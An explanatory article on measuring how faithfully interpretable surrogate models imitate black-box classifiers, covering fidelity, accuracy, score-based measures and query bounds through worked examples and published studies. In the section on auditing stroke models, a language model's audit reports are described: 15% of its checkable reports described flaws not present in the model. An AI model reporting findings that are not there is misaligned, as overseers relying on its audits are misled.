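# Measuring how faithfully a white-box model reproduces a black-box model: fidelity, accuracy gains and balanced accuracy

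## The models being compared

A white-box surrogate is a small, readable model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates a larger model too complicated for a person to follow. Researchers build surrogates for neural networks, random forests (collections of decision trees, often several hundred, that make a combined prediction) and other models that predict well but are hard to interpret. Measures of a surrogate's quality include how often it agrees with the larger model, how often it is correct, and how much more often it is correct than a trivial rule that always gives the same answer. A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When one of the possible answers is rare, even a poor surrogate can agree with the larger model, or be correct, in a very high percentage of cases.

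The idea comes from work on neural networks. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems on top of neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network to show users how the system reached its conclusions. Much of the literature is still called "rule extraction", and the field is still active. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, used 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulated problems to compare 12 methods for turning a random forest into something readable.

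### Classifiers, black boxes and white boxes

A classifier is a function that takes the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. In the simplest setting there are two classes, positive and negative. Each case also has a true label, the class it actually belongs to. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a learning algorithm produces a classifier from a training set of cases with their true labels. The researcher then runs the classifier on a separate test set and measures its accuracy, the share of predictions that match the true labels. The test cases must be new to the classifier because a model can score well on its training cases by memorising them.

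Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, call a model a black box if its internal structure is complex, as in a neural network, and a white box if a person can understand it fairly easily, as with a shallow decision tree. A model can be a black box even if nothing about it is secret, because an engineer may have every parameter of a network and still be unable to say why it classified a given patient as positive.

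A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node tests the features, typically whether one of them exceeds a threshold, and the result determines which branch the case follows. The case ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted class. A rule list writes similar tests as text, such as "if the patient is over 65 and has high blood pressure, predict positive; otherwise, if the patient smokes, predict positive; otherwise, predict negative." The first rule whose conditions hold gives the prediction. Guidotti and colleagues point out that every path from the top of a tree to a leaf can be rewritten as an if-then rule. They also warn that an ordered list can be harder to read than it looks, since a later rule applies only to cases that matched none of the earlier ones.

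### How researchers make a surrogate

The same learning algorithm can produce an ordinary decision tree or a surrogate tree, depending on the labels it is trained on. The tool in *ReasonX* (2026), which answers users' queries about a model's decisions, builds a surrogate tree with a few lines of code that train a neural network, collect its predicted classes, and fit the tree to those instead of the original classes. Mairhöfer and colleagues use the established name "oracle coaching" for this, where the oracle is the black box. The full procedure has four steps.

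1. Train the black box on the training cases and their true labels.
2. Gather the cases from which the surrogate will learn. They can be the training cases themselves, artificial cases from a generator, or both.
3. Run the black box on each of these cases and record the class it predicts.
4. Fit a small tree or rule list to the cases, with the recorded predictions as the labels to learn.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call the black box the teacher and write the surrogate's task as an optimisation problem:

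$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $h$ is the teacher and $\mathcal{G}$ is a family of readable models, such as all decision trees. The term $L(g, h)$ grows as the surrogate $g$ differs more from the teacher, $R(g)$ grows as the surrogate gets more complex, and $\lambda$ sets how much imitation to give up for a simpler model. The formula doesn't include the true labels, which influence the surrogate only through what the teacher has learned from them.

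Step 2 allows artificial cases because the black box can label any number of them, whereas true labels often take money or time to obtain. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this in TREPAN, a 1995 algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. Ordinary tree learners have very few cases for choosing the splits near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the remaining cases. At each node, TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path down to that node, gets the network's label for each, and then picks a split. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases for every split. One of their data sets, on heart disease, contains 303 patients, so most of the cases considered for any split in that tree were artificial.

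The choice of generator matters because it determines which parts of the feature space the surrogate learns from. TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature separately, so it can produce combinations of values that never occur in real cases. Arzamasov and colleagues tested more than a dozen generators. The simplest draws each feature uniformly between its lowest and highest value in the training set, while others estimate how the features vary together and sample from that. Their procedure departs slightly from training the surrogate only on the black box's labels, because the 100 or 400 real training cases they started with kept their true labels. For decision trees, most of the generators added cases labelled by the black box to reach a total of 100,000, so these trees still learned almost entirely from the black box.

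This procedure needs only the black box's predictions, so it works on a neural network, a random forest or a commercial scoring system that accepts queries. Zhou, following an earlier classification, calls such methods "pedagogical". "Decompositional" methods instead derive rules from the individual units of a network and then combine them.

### Explaining the black box or replacing it

People build surrogates either to explain a black box or to replace it. A hospital that intends to keep its black box in service might use a surrogate to understand what drives the predictions, but not to classify patients. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, likens this kind of surrogate to a scientific instrument for examining the black box and exposing its flaws. Alternatively, the hospital might want a readable model to classify patients, in which case it can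 discard the black box after using it to train the surrogate. Zhou calls the first project rule extraction "for" neural networks and the second rule extraction "using" neural networks.

Training a white box with the help of a black box can give a better model than training it directly on the true labels. The usual explanation is a shortage of data. Arzamasov and colleagues note that an accurate white box tends to need a large training set, which often does not exist; a black box that has learned well from a small one can supply the missing labels. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) gives a toy example using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. A decision tree of depth five scored 0.63 after ordinary training. With a boosted ensemble of trees as its oracle,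 a tree of the same depth scored 0.77, against 0.84 for the ensemble itself. This is one artificial data set, chosen to illustrate a method, so it is little evidence of how often using a black box helps.

The purpose determines which score deserves priority, and the two purposes come into conflict wherever the black box is wrong.

### The four criteria of 1995

Most evaluations of surrogates derive from a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed for rules extracted from neural networks in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). According to *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), they classified extraction techniques along five dimensions, including rule quality, which they divided into fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou, who still considered this the prevailing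 framework in 2004, defines these criteria. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network predict the same class. Accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test cases in the same way. Researchers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule.

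Fidelity and accuracy are easy to calculate once the predictions are available, but comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as the model, and very few studies measure it directly. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged this and used the size of the tree as a proxy. Most later work also uses size, usually the number of leaves or internal nodes in a tree, its depth, or the number of rules in a list. Guidotti and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation and add that experts in a field may prefer a larger model to a smaller one.

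Different measures of complexity can also rank the same models differently. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.8 internal nodes, while trees learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm, averaged 17.5. But a single TREPAN split can combine several conditions ("at least two of these three"), and when Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, TREPAN's trees were larger, at 20.8 against 17.5. Mairhöfer and colleagues report a more extreme case, using a method that places a regression equation inside each node of a tree. When such a tree made no splits, its measured complexity was zero, although the reader still had an equation to interpret.

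A surrogate's size also limits how well it can do on the other criteria, so a percentage for fidelity or accuracy is informative only alongside the model's size. A tree with thousands of leaves might match the black box almost perfectly but be of no use to a reader. Arzamasov and colleagues criticize some earlier papers for reporting on models with hundreds of rules, and in one set of their own experiments they allowed each tree at most eight leaves.

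### Four predictors and 1,000 test cases

A surrogate's scores also need a point of comparison. The black box is the natural first choice, since a surrogate that copied all of its predictions would have the same accuracy.

The surrogate can also be compared with a directly trained white box, the same kind of readable model trained only on the true labels. This shows what the user could have had without a black box. The comparison is fair only if the two readable models differ only in their training labels. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore built their reference tree and one of their surrogate trees with the same software and settings, including the requirement that every leaf hold at least 10% of the training cases.

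The simplest baseline is the majority-class predictor, which predicts the most common class for every case, regardless of its features. Arzamasov and colleagues used it as the zero point for their scores in a study of 30 data sets, because many of those had classes of unequal size. Class imbalance, where one class is much more common than another, is routine in practice. For example, most patients screened for a disease do not have it, and most card payments are not fraudulent.

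When classes are imbalanced, it helps to score each class separately. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that a model predicts as positive, and the true negative rate is the share of negative cases that it predicts as negative. Accuracy is the average of these two rates weighted by class size, so the larger class dominates it.

In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive and 900 truly negative. The black box predicts "positive" for 60 of the positives and 20 of the negatives. The table sorts the cases into four groups by true label and black-box prediction, and its last two columns give the surrogate's predictions within each group.

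| True label | Black box predicts | Cases | Surrogate predicts positive | Surrogate predicts negative |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | Positive | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Positive | Negative | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Negative | Positive | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Negative | Negative | 880 | 10 | 870 |
| **All cases** | | **1,000** | **60** | **940** |

The black box is correct on 60 positives and 880 negatives, for a total of 940 cases. Its true positive rate is 60% and its true negative rate is 880 out of 900, or 97.8%. The surrogate correctly identifies 42 positives: 36 that the black box also found and 6 that the black box missed. It is correct on 882 negatives: the 870 in the last group and 12 that the black box wrongly called positive. Its total is 924. Suppose also that a directly trained white box is correct on 914 cases. The majority-class predictor always predicts "negative", so it is correct on all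 900 negatives.

| Predictor | Labels it learned from | Correct cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Black box | True labels | 940 | 94.0% |
| Surrogate | Black box's predictions | 924 | 92.4% |
| Directly trained white box | True labels | 914 | 91.4% |
| Majority-class predictor | True labels (only to find the commonest class) | 900 | 90.0% |

The scores in the top and bottom rows of this table differ by only four percentage points, although the black box identifies 60 of the 100 positive cases and the majority-class predictor identifies none.

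## Fidelity

The accuracies in the last table compare each predictor with the true labels. Fidelity is the same calculation with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. For test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a surrogate $g$ and a black box $h$,

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity}(g,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = h(x_i)]$$

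where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, accordingly describe fidelity as accuracy relative to the complex model. The second formula contains no true labels, so a researcher can compute it on cases whose true class nobody knows.

For the running example, this means ignoring the true labels and sorting the 1,000 cases by the two models' predictions.

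| | Surrogate predicts positive | Surrogate predicts negative | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Black box predicts positive** | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| **Black box predicts negative** | 16 | 904 | 920 |
| **All cases** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 44 + 904 = 948 cases, so the surrogate's fidelity is 94.8%. A rule that always predicts "negative" would agree with the black box on 920 cases.

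Another 1,000 cases from the same population would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of a share $F$ is $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$, which is 0.7 percentage points here, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, 1.4 points either way. The surrogate's fidelity in the whole population therefore probably lies between 93.4% and 96.2%. A researcher with plenty of unlabelled cases can easily narrow this range, since about 7,600 of them would reduce the margin to half a point.

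### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 experiment with TREPAN is a good early example of how to report fidelity, because it gives the figure alongside the accuracies of the network, the extracted tree and two other trees for comparison. Craven and Shavlik used four data sets: Congressional voting records (435 cases), heart disease (303), promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts (468), and protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000). They ran ten-fold cross-validation on the first three, using each tenth of the data once to test models trained on the other nine tenths. They used four folds for the protein-coding data.

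They allowed each tree at most 15 internal nodes, the size of a complete tree with four levels of tests. Fidelity also set the order in which the tree grew. At each step, TREPAN expanded the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network among those cases. The new tests therefore went first to the places with the most disagreement.

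| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| **TREPAN fidelity** | **94.1%** | **85.7%** | **92.4%** | **95.9%** |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which learned from the true labels, on all four data sets. The differences were statistically significant on all but the promoters data set. ID2-of-3 is the more informative comparison because its splits can combine several conditions, as TREPAN's can, so the form of the splits alone can't explain TREPAN's higher accuracy.

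Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The heart disease data set has only 303 patients, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, so the difference in fidelity between heart disease and voting could easily be chance. Fidelity on the promoter data set is lower by more than chance would explain. That is also the only data set where the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was imitating.

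### Agreement on labels and agreement on scores

Later researchers have used the word "fidelity" for several different calculations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI models and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The metrics in one group compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's. The review's online catalogue at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists accuracy, F1, correlation and mean squared error (for which lower is better) among the variants. A fidelity of 0.9 could therefore be an accuracy, an F1 score or a correlation.

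Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score when there are two classes, with the black box's labels in place of the true ones. In the running example, the surrogate predicts 60 positives, the black box predicts 80, and they share 44, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 44}{60 + 80} = 0.63$$

The same predictions thus have a fidelity of 94.8% by one measure and 0.63 by another. The difference comes from the 904 cases that both models classify as negative, which make up most of the first figure and aren't counted in the second.

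Readers also have to check which labels an F1 score refers to. On a prostate cancer data set of 97 cases, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest had an F1 score of 0.900 against the forest's labels, while the forest had an F1 score of 0.749 against the true labels.

Many black boxes produce a number before they produce a class. A network might give a patient a score of 0.83, its estimated probability that the patient is positive, and then predict "positive" because the score is above 0.5. If the surrogate also gives scores, a researcher can compare the two sets of numbers directly. The simplest comparison is the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the two scores regardless of sign. Another is $R^2$, which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses to measure how well a linear formula imitates a neural network. Writing $s_h$ and $s_g$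 for the scores of the black box and the surrogate, and $\bar{s}_h$ for the black box's average score,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(s_h(x_i) - s_g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(s_h(x_i) - \bar{s}_h\right)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the scores are identical. A surrogate that gives every case the black box's average score gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative value.

Two models can agree on every label while their scores are far apart. In this invented example with six patients, both models predict "positive" for scores above 0.5.

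| Patient | Black box's score | Surrogate's score | Difference | Label from both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Positive |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Positive |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Positive |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Negative |
| E | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Negative |
| F | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Negative |

Fidelity on labels is 100%, but the mean absolute difference is 0.35 and $R^2$ is −0.02, slightly worse than giving everyone a score of 0.5. This matters if anyone uses the scores. For example, a hospital with one free bed would give it to patient A if it used the black box's ranking and to patient C if it used the surrogate's. If the hospital raised the threshold to 0.7, the black box would label A and B positive, the surrogate would label only C positive, and fidelity on labels would fall to 50%. Labels can also differ when scores are almost equal, as with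 scores of 0.51 and 0.49 at a threshold of 0.5.

When there are more than two classes, a score-based measure has to compare whole sets of probabilities. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) studies "student" neural networks trained to imitate "teacher" networks. It reports the share of cases on which student and teacher have the same top class, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one case, with teacher probabilities $p_c$ and student probabilities $q_c$, this divergence is $\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

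The paper also points out that, on any of these measures, two models may agree simply because both are good at the task. As a check, the researchers train a second student in the same way from a different, independent teacher, and measure how well it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as well as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence and is little evidence of imitation. The same check would work for a decision tree, but it would require training a second black box.

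### An audit of stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) use score-based fidelity in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They wanted to know whether a language model could describe a clinical model and find its faults by querying it. Using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, they trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy. The flaws either reversed the effect of a known risk factor, lowered the predicted risk for one subgroup of patients, or added an implausible jump in risk.

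OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code that sent invented patients to the model and returned the model's log-odds, but it had no access to the model's internals. Log-odds express a probability $p$ as $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. Unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit, so they suit surrogates that are sums of terms.

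Each run produced a surrogate equation. Its terms could be linear, take effect only above a threshold, or multiply two features. For comparison, an analyst fitted a simpler equation with 42 terms to each model. Liu and Yang measured fidelity on the features of 7,686 patients who had joined the trial after those in the training set, without using the patients' actual outcomes.

| Audited model | $R^2$, GPT-6 Astra | $R^2$, analyst | Mean difference in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra | Mean difference in log-odds, analyst |
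|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| **All 32 models** | **0.976** | **0.959** | **0.126** | **0.186** |

The mean difference is easier to interpret than $R^2$ because you can convert it into a change in risk. Among the later patients, 21.5% died within six months. For a patient with that predicted risk, an error of 0.126 in the log-odds would raise the prediction to 23.7%, and the neural networks' average error of 0.269 would raise it to 26.4%. The $R^2$ values for logistic regression and neural networks look close, at 0.995 and 0.941, but the mean difference is 27 times as large for the networks.

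GPT-6 Astra's equations had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, so part of their advantage may come from length. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician couldn't read such an equation at a glance and that a shorter one would be less faithful. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two neural networks without planted flaws, as well as query access, raised the mean $R^2$ only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951.

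GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and the three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. The rest of the audit was not reliable, despite the high fidelity. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check against the model, and 60% failed the check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described irregularities that were real but small. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The results come from only one language model and one data set.

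### The same surrogate on different inputs

A fidelity score depends on the inputs used as well as on the two models. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) defines fidelity on a finite set as the share of its members on which the models agree, and "probabilistic fidelity" as the probability that they agree on a random case from a stated distribution. The first is a good estimate of the second only if the set is a random sample from that distribution.

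*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a minimal example of how high fidelity on one dataset can disappear on another. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one is above zero the other is too. The black box predicts "positive" if $x_2 \geq 0$, and the surrogate predicts "positive" if $x_1 \geq 0$. They agree on every case, even though they use different features. If the features are instead independent and each is above zero half the time, the two models agree on only 50% of cases, which is no better than chance.

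A generator that draws each feature separately, as TREPAN's does, breaks correlations in this way. The surrogate in the example would have a fidelity of 100% on held-out real cases and 50% on generated ones. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that wants to understand its black box's predictions for patients should care mainly about fidelity on real cases, as long as its future patients resemble the past ones.

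An explanation may be less faithful when the population changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations of a neural network from one group, such as defendants in one US state, and measured their fidelity on another, such as defendants in a second state. With MUSE, an existing method that summarises a whole black box as if-then rules, fidelity fell from 0.75 to 0.59 on the bail data and from 0.79 to 0.61 on health records from two California counties. Their own method seeks the explanation with the highest fidelity under the worst of many small shifts in the features. The fidelity of its best version fell less, from 0.82 to 0.77 on the bail data. The first figure in each pair comes from the training cases, though, so some of the drop would probably have occurred on new cases from the same state or county.

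The drop in fidelity from training to test cases can be large. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) extracted decision trees from neural networks on 25 data sets. Each leaf estimated its fidelity as the share of its training cases for which the network predicted the leaf's class. Mean fidelity on the test cases was 88.3%, and the trees' estimates were six points too high on average. On the worst data set, which has 208 sonar readings, the estimate was 19 points above the true figure of 71.5%. This is why fidelity is measured on held-out cases, even though the surrogate's training labels are the black box's own predictions.

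Even within one test set, average fidelity can hide large differences. Johansson and colleagues also extracted a tree from a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, using data on 12,665 molecules. They set some cases aside to correct the estimates in the leaves. The corrected estimate of fidelity was between 96% and 100% in one leaf but between 45% and 66% in another, so the tree did not reliably match the network's predictions for the molecules in that second leaf.

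Eshbaugh found a similar contrast using data on California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on districts in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network's predictions was about 0.65 on such districts and in the highest-income tenth, but only 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's behaviour is highly nonlinear in the lowest-income districts. The network's predictions may also vary less among those districts, which would shrink the denominator of $R^2$ and lower the score for the same errors.

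The smallest set of inputs on which fidelity is commonly measured is the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, generates altered copies of one case, gets the black box's output for each, and fits a simple surrogate to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measured $R^2$ on such copies and averaged it over many cases. On the California housing data, linear surrogates scored 0.297, ordinary decision trees 0.890, and trees with softened splits 0.960. On a diabetes data set, linear surrogates did better than ordinary trees (0.886 against 0.562).

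The $R^2$ of 0.297 can't be compared with the 0.65 that Eshbaugh found for the same housing data, because the networks were different and so were the cases. Eshbaugh's figure describes real cases from across the middle of the income range, while 0.297 describes artificial variations on single cases. The lower figure therefore doesn't contradict the expectation that a linear formula fits better in a small neighbourhood than across a whole data set.

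### How many queries guarantee a given fidelity

Because a black box can label as many cases as the researcher likes, it is possible to choose a fidelity in advance and work out how many queries would guarantee it with a given probability. The number is smallest if the surrogate is already finished. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, who extract small state machines from networks that classify sequences, use

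$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

fresh queries, where $\gamma$ is the allowed error in the measured fidelity and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a larger error. For an error of five points and 95% confidence, this gives 600 queries. A surrogate that agreed with the black box on 95% of them would have a true fidelity of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The black box can be of any kind and any size, but the guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the queries.

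For the 1,000 test cases of the running example, the same formula gives a lower bound of 90.9% on the surrogate's fidelity. This bound is looser than the earlier margin of 1.4 points because the formula must hold for any true fidelity, and shares near 95% vary less from sample to sample than shares near 50%.

More queries are necessary if the surrogate learns from the same queries that certify it. The learning algorithm chooses from an enormous number of possible trees, and one of the bad ones might fit the sample by luck. Ozaki and colleagues allow for this by counting the trees. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of trees that the algorithm could produce, $k$ the number of disagreements with the black box that the researcher will tolerate in the sample, $1-\epsilon$ the desired fidelity and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. Their condition on the number of queries $m$, with its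 logarithm written out as a sum, is

$$m \geq k + \frac{k + \ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(k+1) + (k-1)\ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

together with $m \geq k/\epsilon$. In one of their settings there are 22 yes-or-no features and trees with 10 internal nodes, and they put the number of possible trees at $10^{22}$. For a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% probability, and up to 10 disagreements in the sample, the formula gives 409 queries.

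A direct calculation shows why 409 queries are enough. A tree with a fidelity below 80% disagrees with the black box on more than one case in five, so it should produce more than 80 disagreements in 409 queries. The probability that it produces 10 or fewer is at most about $8 \times 10^{-27}$. Multiplying by $10^{22}$ trees gives a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that any bad tree passes. This is far below the 1 in 10 that the researcher asked for, so the formula is conservative here.

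Ozaki and colleagues also assume that some tree in the family matches the black box exactly, which is unlikely for a real network and a small tree. The calculation above doesn't depend on this assumption. Without it, however, a tree with 10 or fewer disagreements may not exist, and if the algorithm can't find one, the researcher has no guarantee to report.

The method was tested on language models that fill in "he" or "she" in a sentence about a person's birth period, location and occupation. Trees with 10 internal nodes kept the disagreements to five or fewer. But five periods, nine locations and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences, so querying each one once would have given the exact fidelity with fewer than 409 queries. The guarantee is more useful for black boxes with too many possible inputs to list.

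## Fidelity versus accuracy

A surrogate that matched the black box on every case would also copy all its mistakes. Zhou encountered this problem with a rule-extraction algorithm that he and two colleagues had published in 2003. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The four criteria of 1995 include both fidelity and accuracy, so he could not use them to choose between the configurations.

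### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

With two classes, Zhou's argument runs as follows.

1. The black box misclassifies some cases. (If it never did, fidelity and accuracy would be the same number.)
2. On each of these cases, the black box predicts one class and the true label is the other.
3. The surrogate has to predict one of the two, so it matches either the black box or the true label, but not both.
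4. Fidelity and accuracy therefore cannot both be 100%.

Zhou imagines adding a case that the network misclassifies to the test set and adjusting the rules to handle it. The rules lose accuracy if they copy the network's mistake and fidelity if they classify the case correctly. With three or more classes, they can also make a different mistake, which lowers both.

Zhou concludes that the criteria for judging a surrogate should depend on its purpose. People who want to replace the black box should judge the surrogate on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore fidelity. If they want to explain the black box, they should ignore accuracy. A surrogate that is more accurate than the black box is then a bad sign, because it can't be showing how the black box works. Several researchers had reported extracted rules that were more accurate than the original network, and Zhou points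 out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to the network's level.

Research practice doesn't always follow this division. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) observe in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* that earlier work on rule extraction from tree ensembles compared methods on predictive performance and neglected fidelity. That comparison makes sense if the rules will replace the ensemble, but it doesn't show how well they explain it.

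### How far the two scores can differ

Zhou's argument rules out two perfect scores, but it doesn't say how large the conflict is. To find out, let $b$ be the share of test cases that only the black box classifies correctly, and $c$ the share that only the surrogate classifies correctly. The two models are equally accurate on all the other cases, so

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \text{accuracy}(h) - b + c$$

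In the running example, only the black box is right on 24 positives and 10 negatives, and only the surrogate is right on 6 positives and 12 negatives. The surrogate is therefore right on 940 − 34 + 18 = 924 cases.

With two classes, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree, so $b + c = 1 - \text{fidelity}$. The difference between $b$ and $c$ can't exceed their sum, which gives

$$|\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(h)| \leq 1 - \text{fidelity}(g,h)$$

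This also holds with more than two classes. The models can then give different wrong predictions for the same input, which lowers fidelity without changing the gap in accuracy.

The black box and surrogate in the example disagree on 52 cases, so the surrogate's accuracy had to be between 88.8% and 99.2%. At 88.8% it would be less accurate than the majority-class predictor, and at 99.2% it would have corrected nearly all of the black box's mistakes.

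The lower limit is useful when true labels are scarce. For example, a hospital that has measured its black box's accuracy once can measure a new surrogate's fidelity on unlabelled patients from the same population and work out the lowest accuracy the surrogate could have. Fidelity is therefore worth measuring even when the aim is to replace the black box.

The models' accuracies also limit how high or low fidelity can be. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* gives the example of independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, although neither imitates the other. In the running example, the black box and surrogate have accuracies of 94.0% and 92.4%, so any two models with those accuracies would agree on at least 86.4% of cases.

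Mairhöfer and colleagues ran a simulation in which models had to recognise a digit from a faulty seven-segment display, with 17 irrelevant features added. A tree trained on the true labels, rather than on the random forest's predictions, agreed with the forest more often than any of the models built to explain it did.

With two classes, readers can also work backwards from published scores to find out which model was right when they disagreed:

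$$b = \frac{(1-\text{fidelity}) + (\text{accuracy}(h) - \text{accuracy}(g))}{2}, \qquad c = (1-\text{fidelity}) - b$$

For example, TREPAN's scores on the promoter data imply that the tree was right in about 40% of its disagreements with the network.

### When fidelity and accuracy rise together

The conflict is limited in the running example. The black box is right on 940 cases, and on these the surrogate gains both fidelity and accuracy by agreeing with it. The surrogate gets 34 of them wrong. Fixing those would raise its fidelity from 94.8% to 98.2% and its accuracy from 92.4% to 95.8%.

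The two aims conflict only on the 60 cases that the black box gets wrong. A surrogate that matched the black box on every other case could copy all 60 mistakes, for 100% fidelity and 94% accuracy, or correct them all, for 94% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Choosing one aim therefore lowers the other measure by at most six percentage points, the black box's error rate. A small tree often has more room to improve on the cases where the aims agree, because it is too simple to reproduce everything that the black box gets right. This may be why fidelity and accuracy can rise together in practice, as Arzamasov and colleagues found in their study of 30 data sets.

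The 60 mistakes still matter to someone using the surrogate to look for flaws in the black box. The surrogate agrees with the black box on 96.4% of the cases the black box gets right, but on only 70% (42 of 60) of the cases it gets wrong. The surrogate reproduces 34 of the 40 missed positives but just 8 of the 20 false alarms, so a hospital that relied on it would get a poor picture of when the black box raises false alarms. Finding this out requires true labels, so they are useful for judging an explanation even if the surrogate's overall accuracy is not.

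Whether more fidelity brings more accuracy depends largely on which model is more accurate to begin with. If the black box is more accurate, it must be right in most of the disagreements (34 out of 52 in the example). Changing the surrogate's prediction to match the black box in ten randomly chosen disagreements would then gain about 6.5 correct predictions and lose about 3.5, on average. If the surrogate is more accurate, the same change would lose more correct predictions than it gained.

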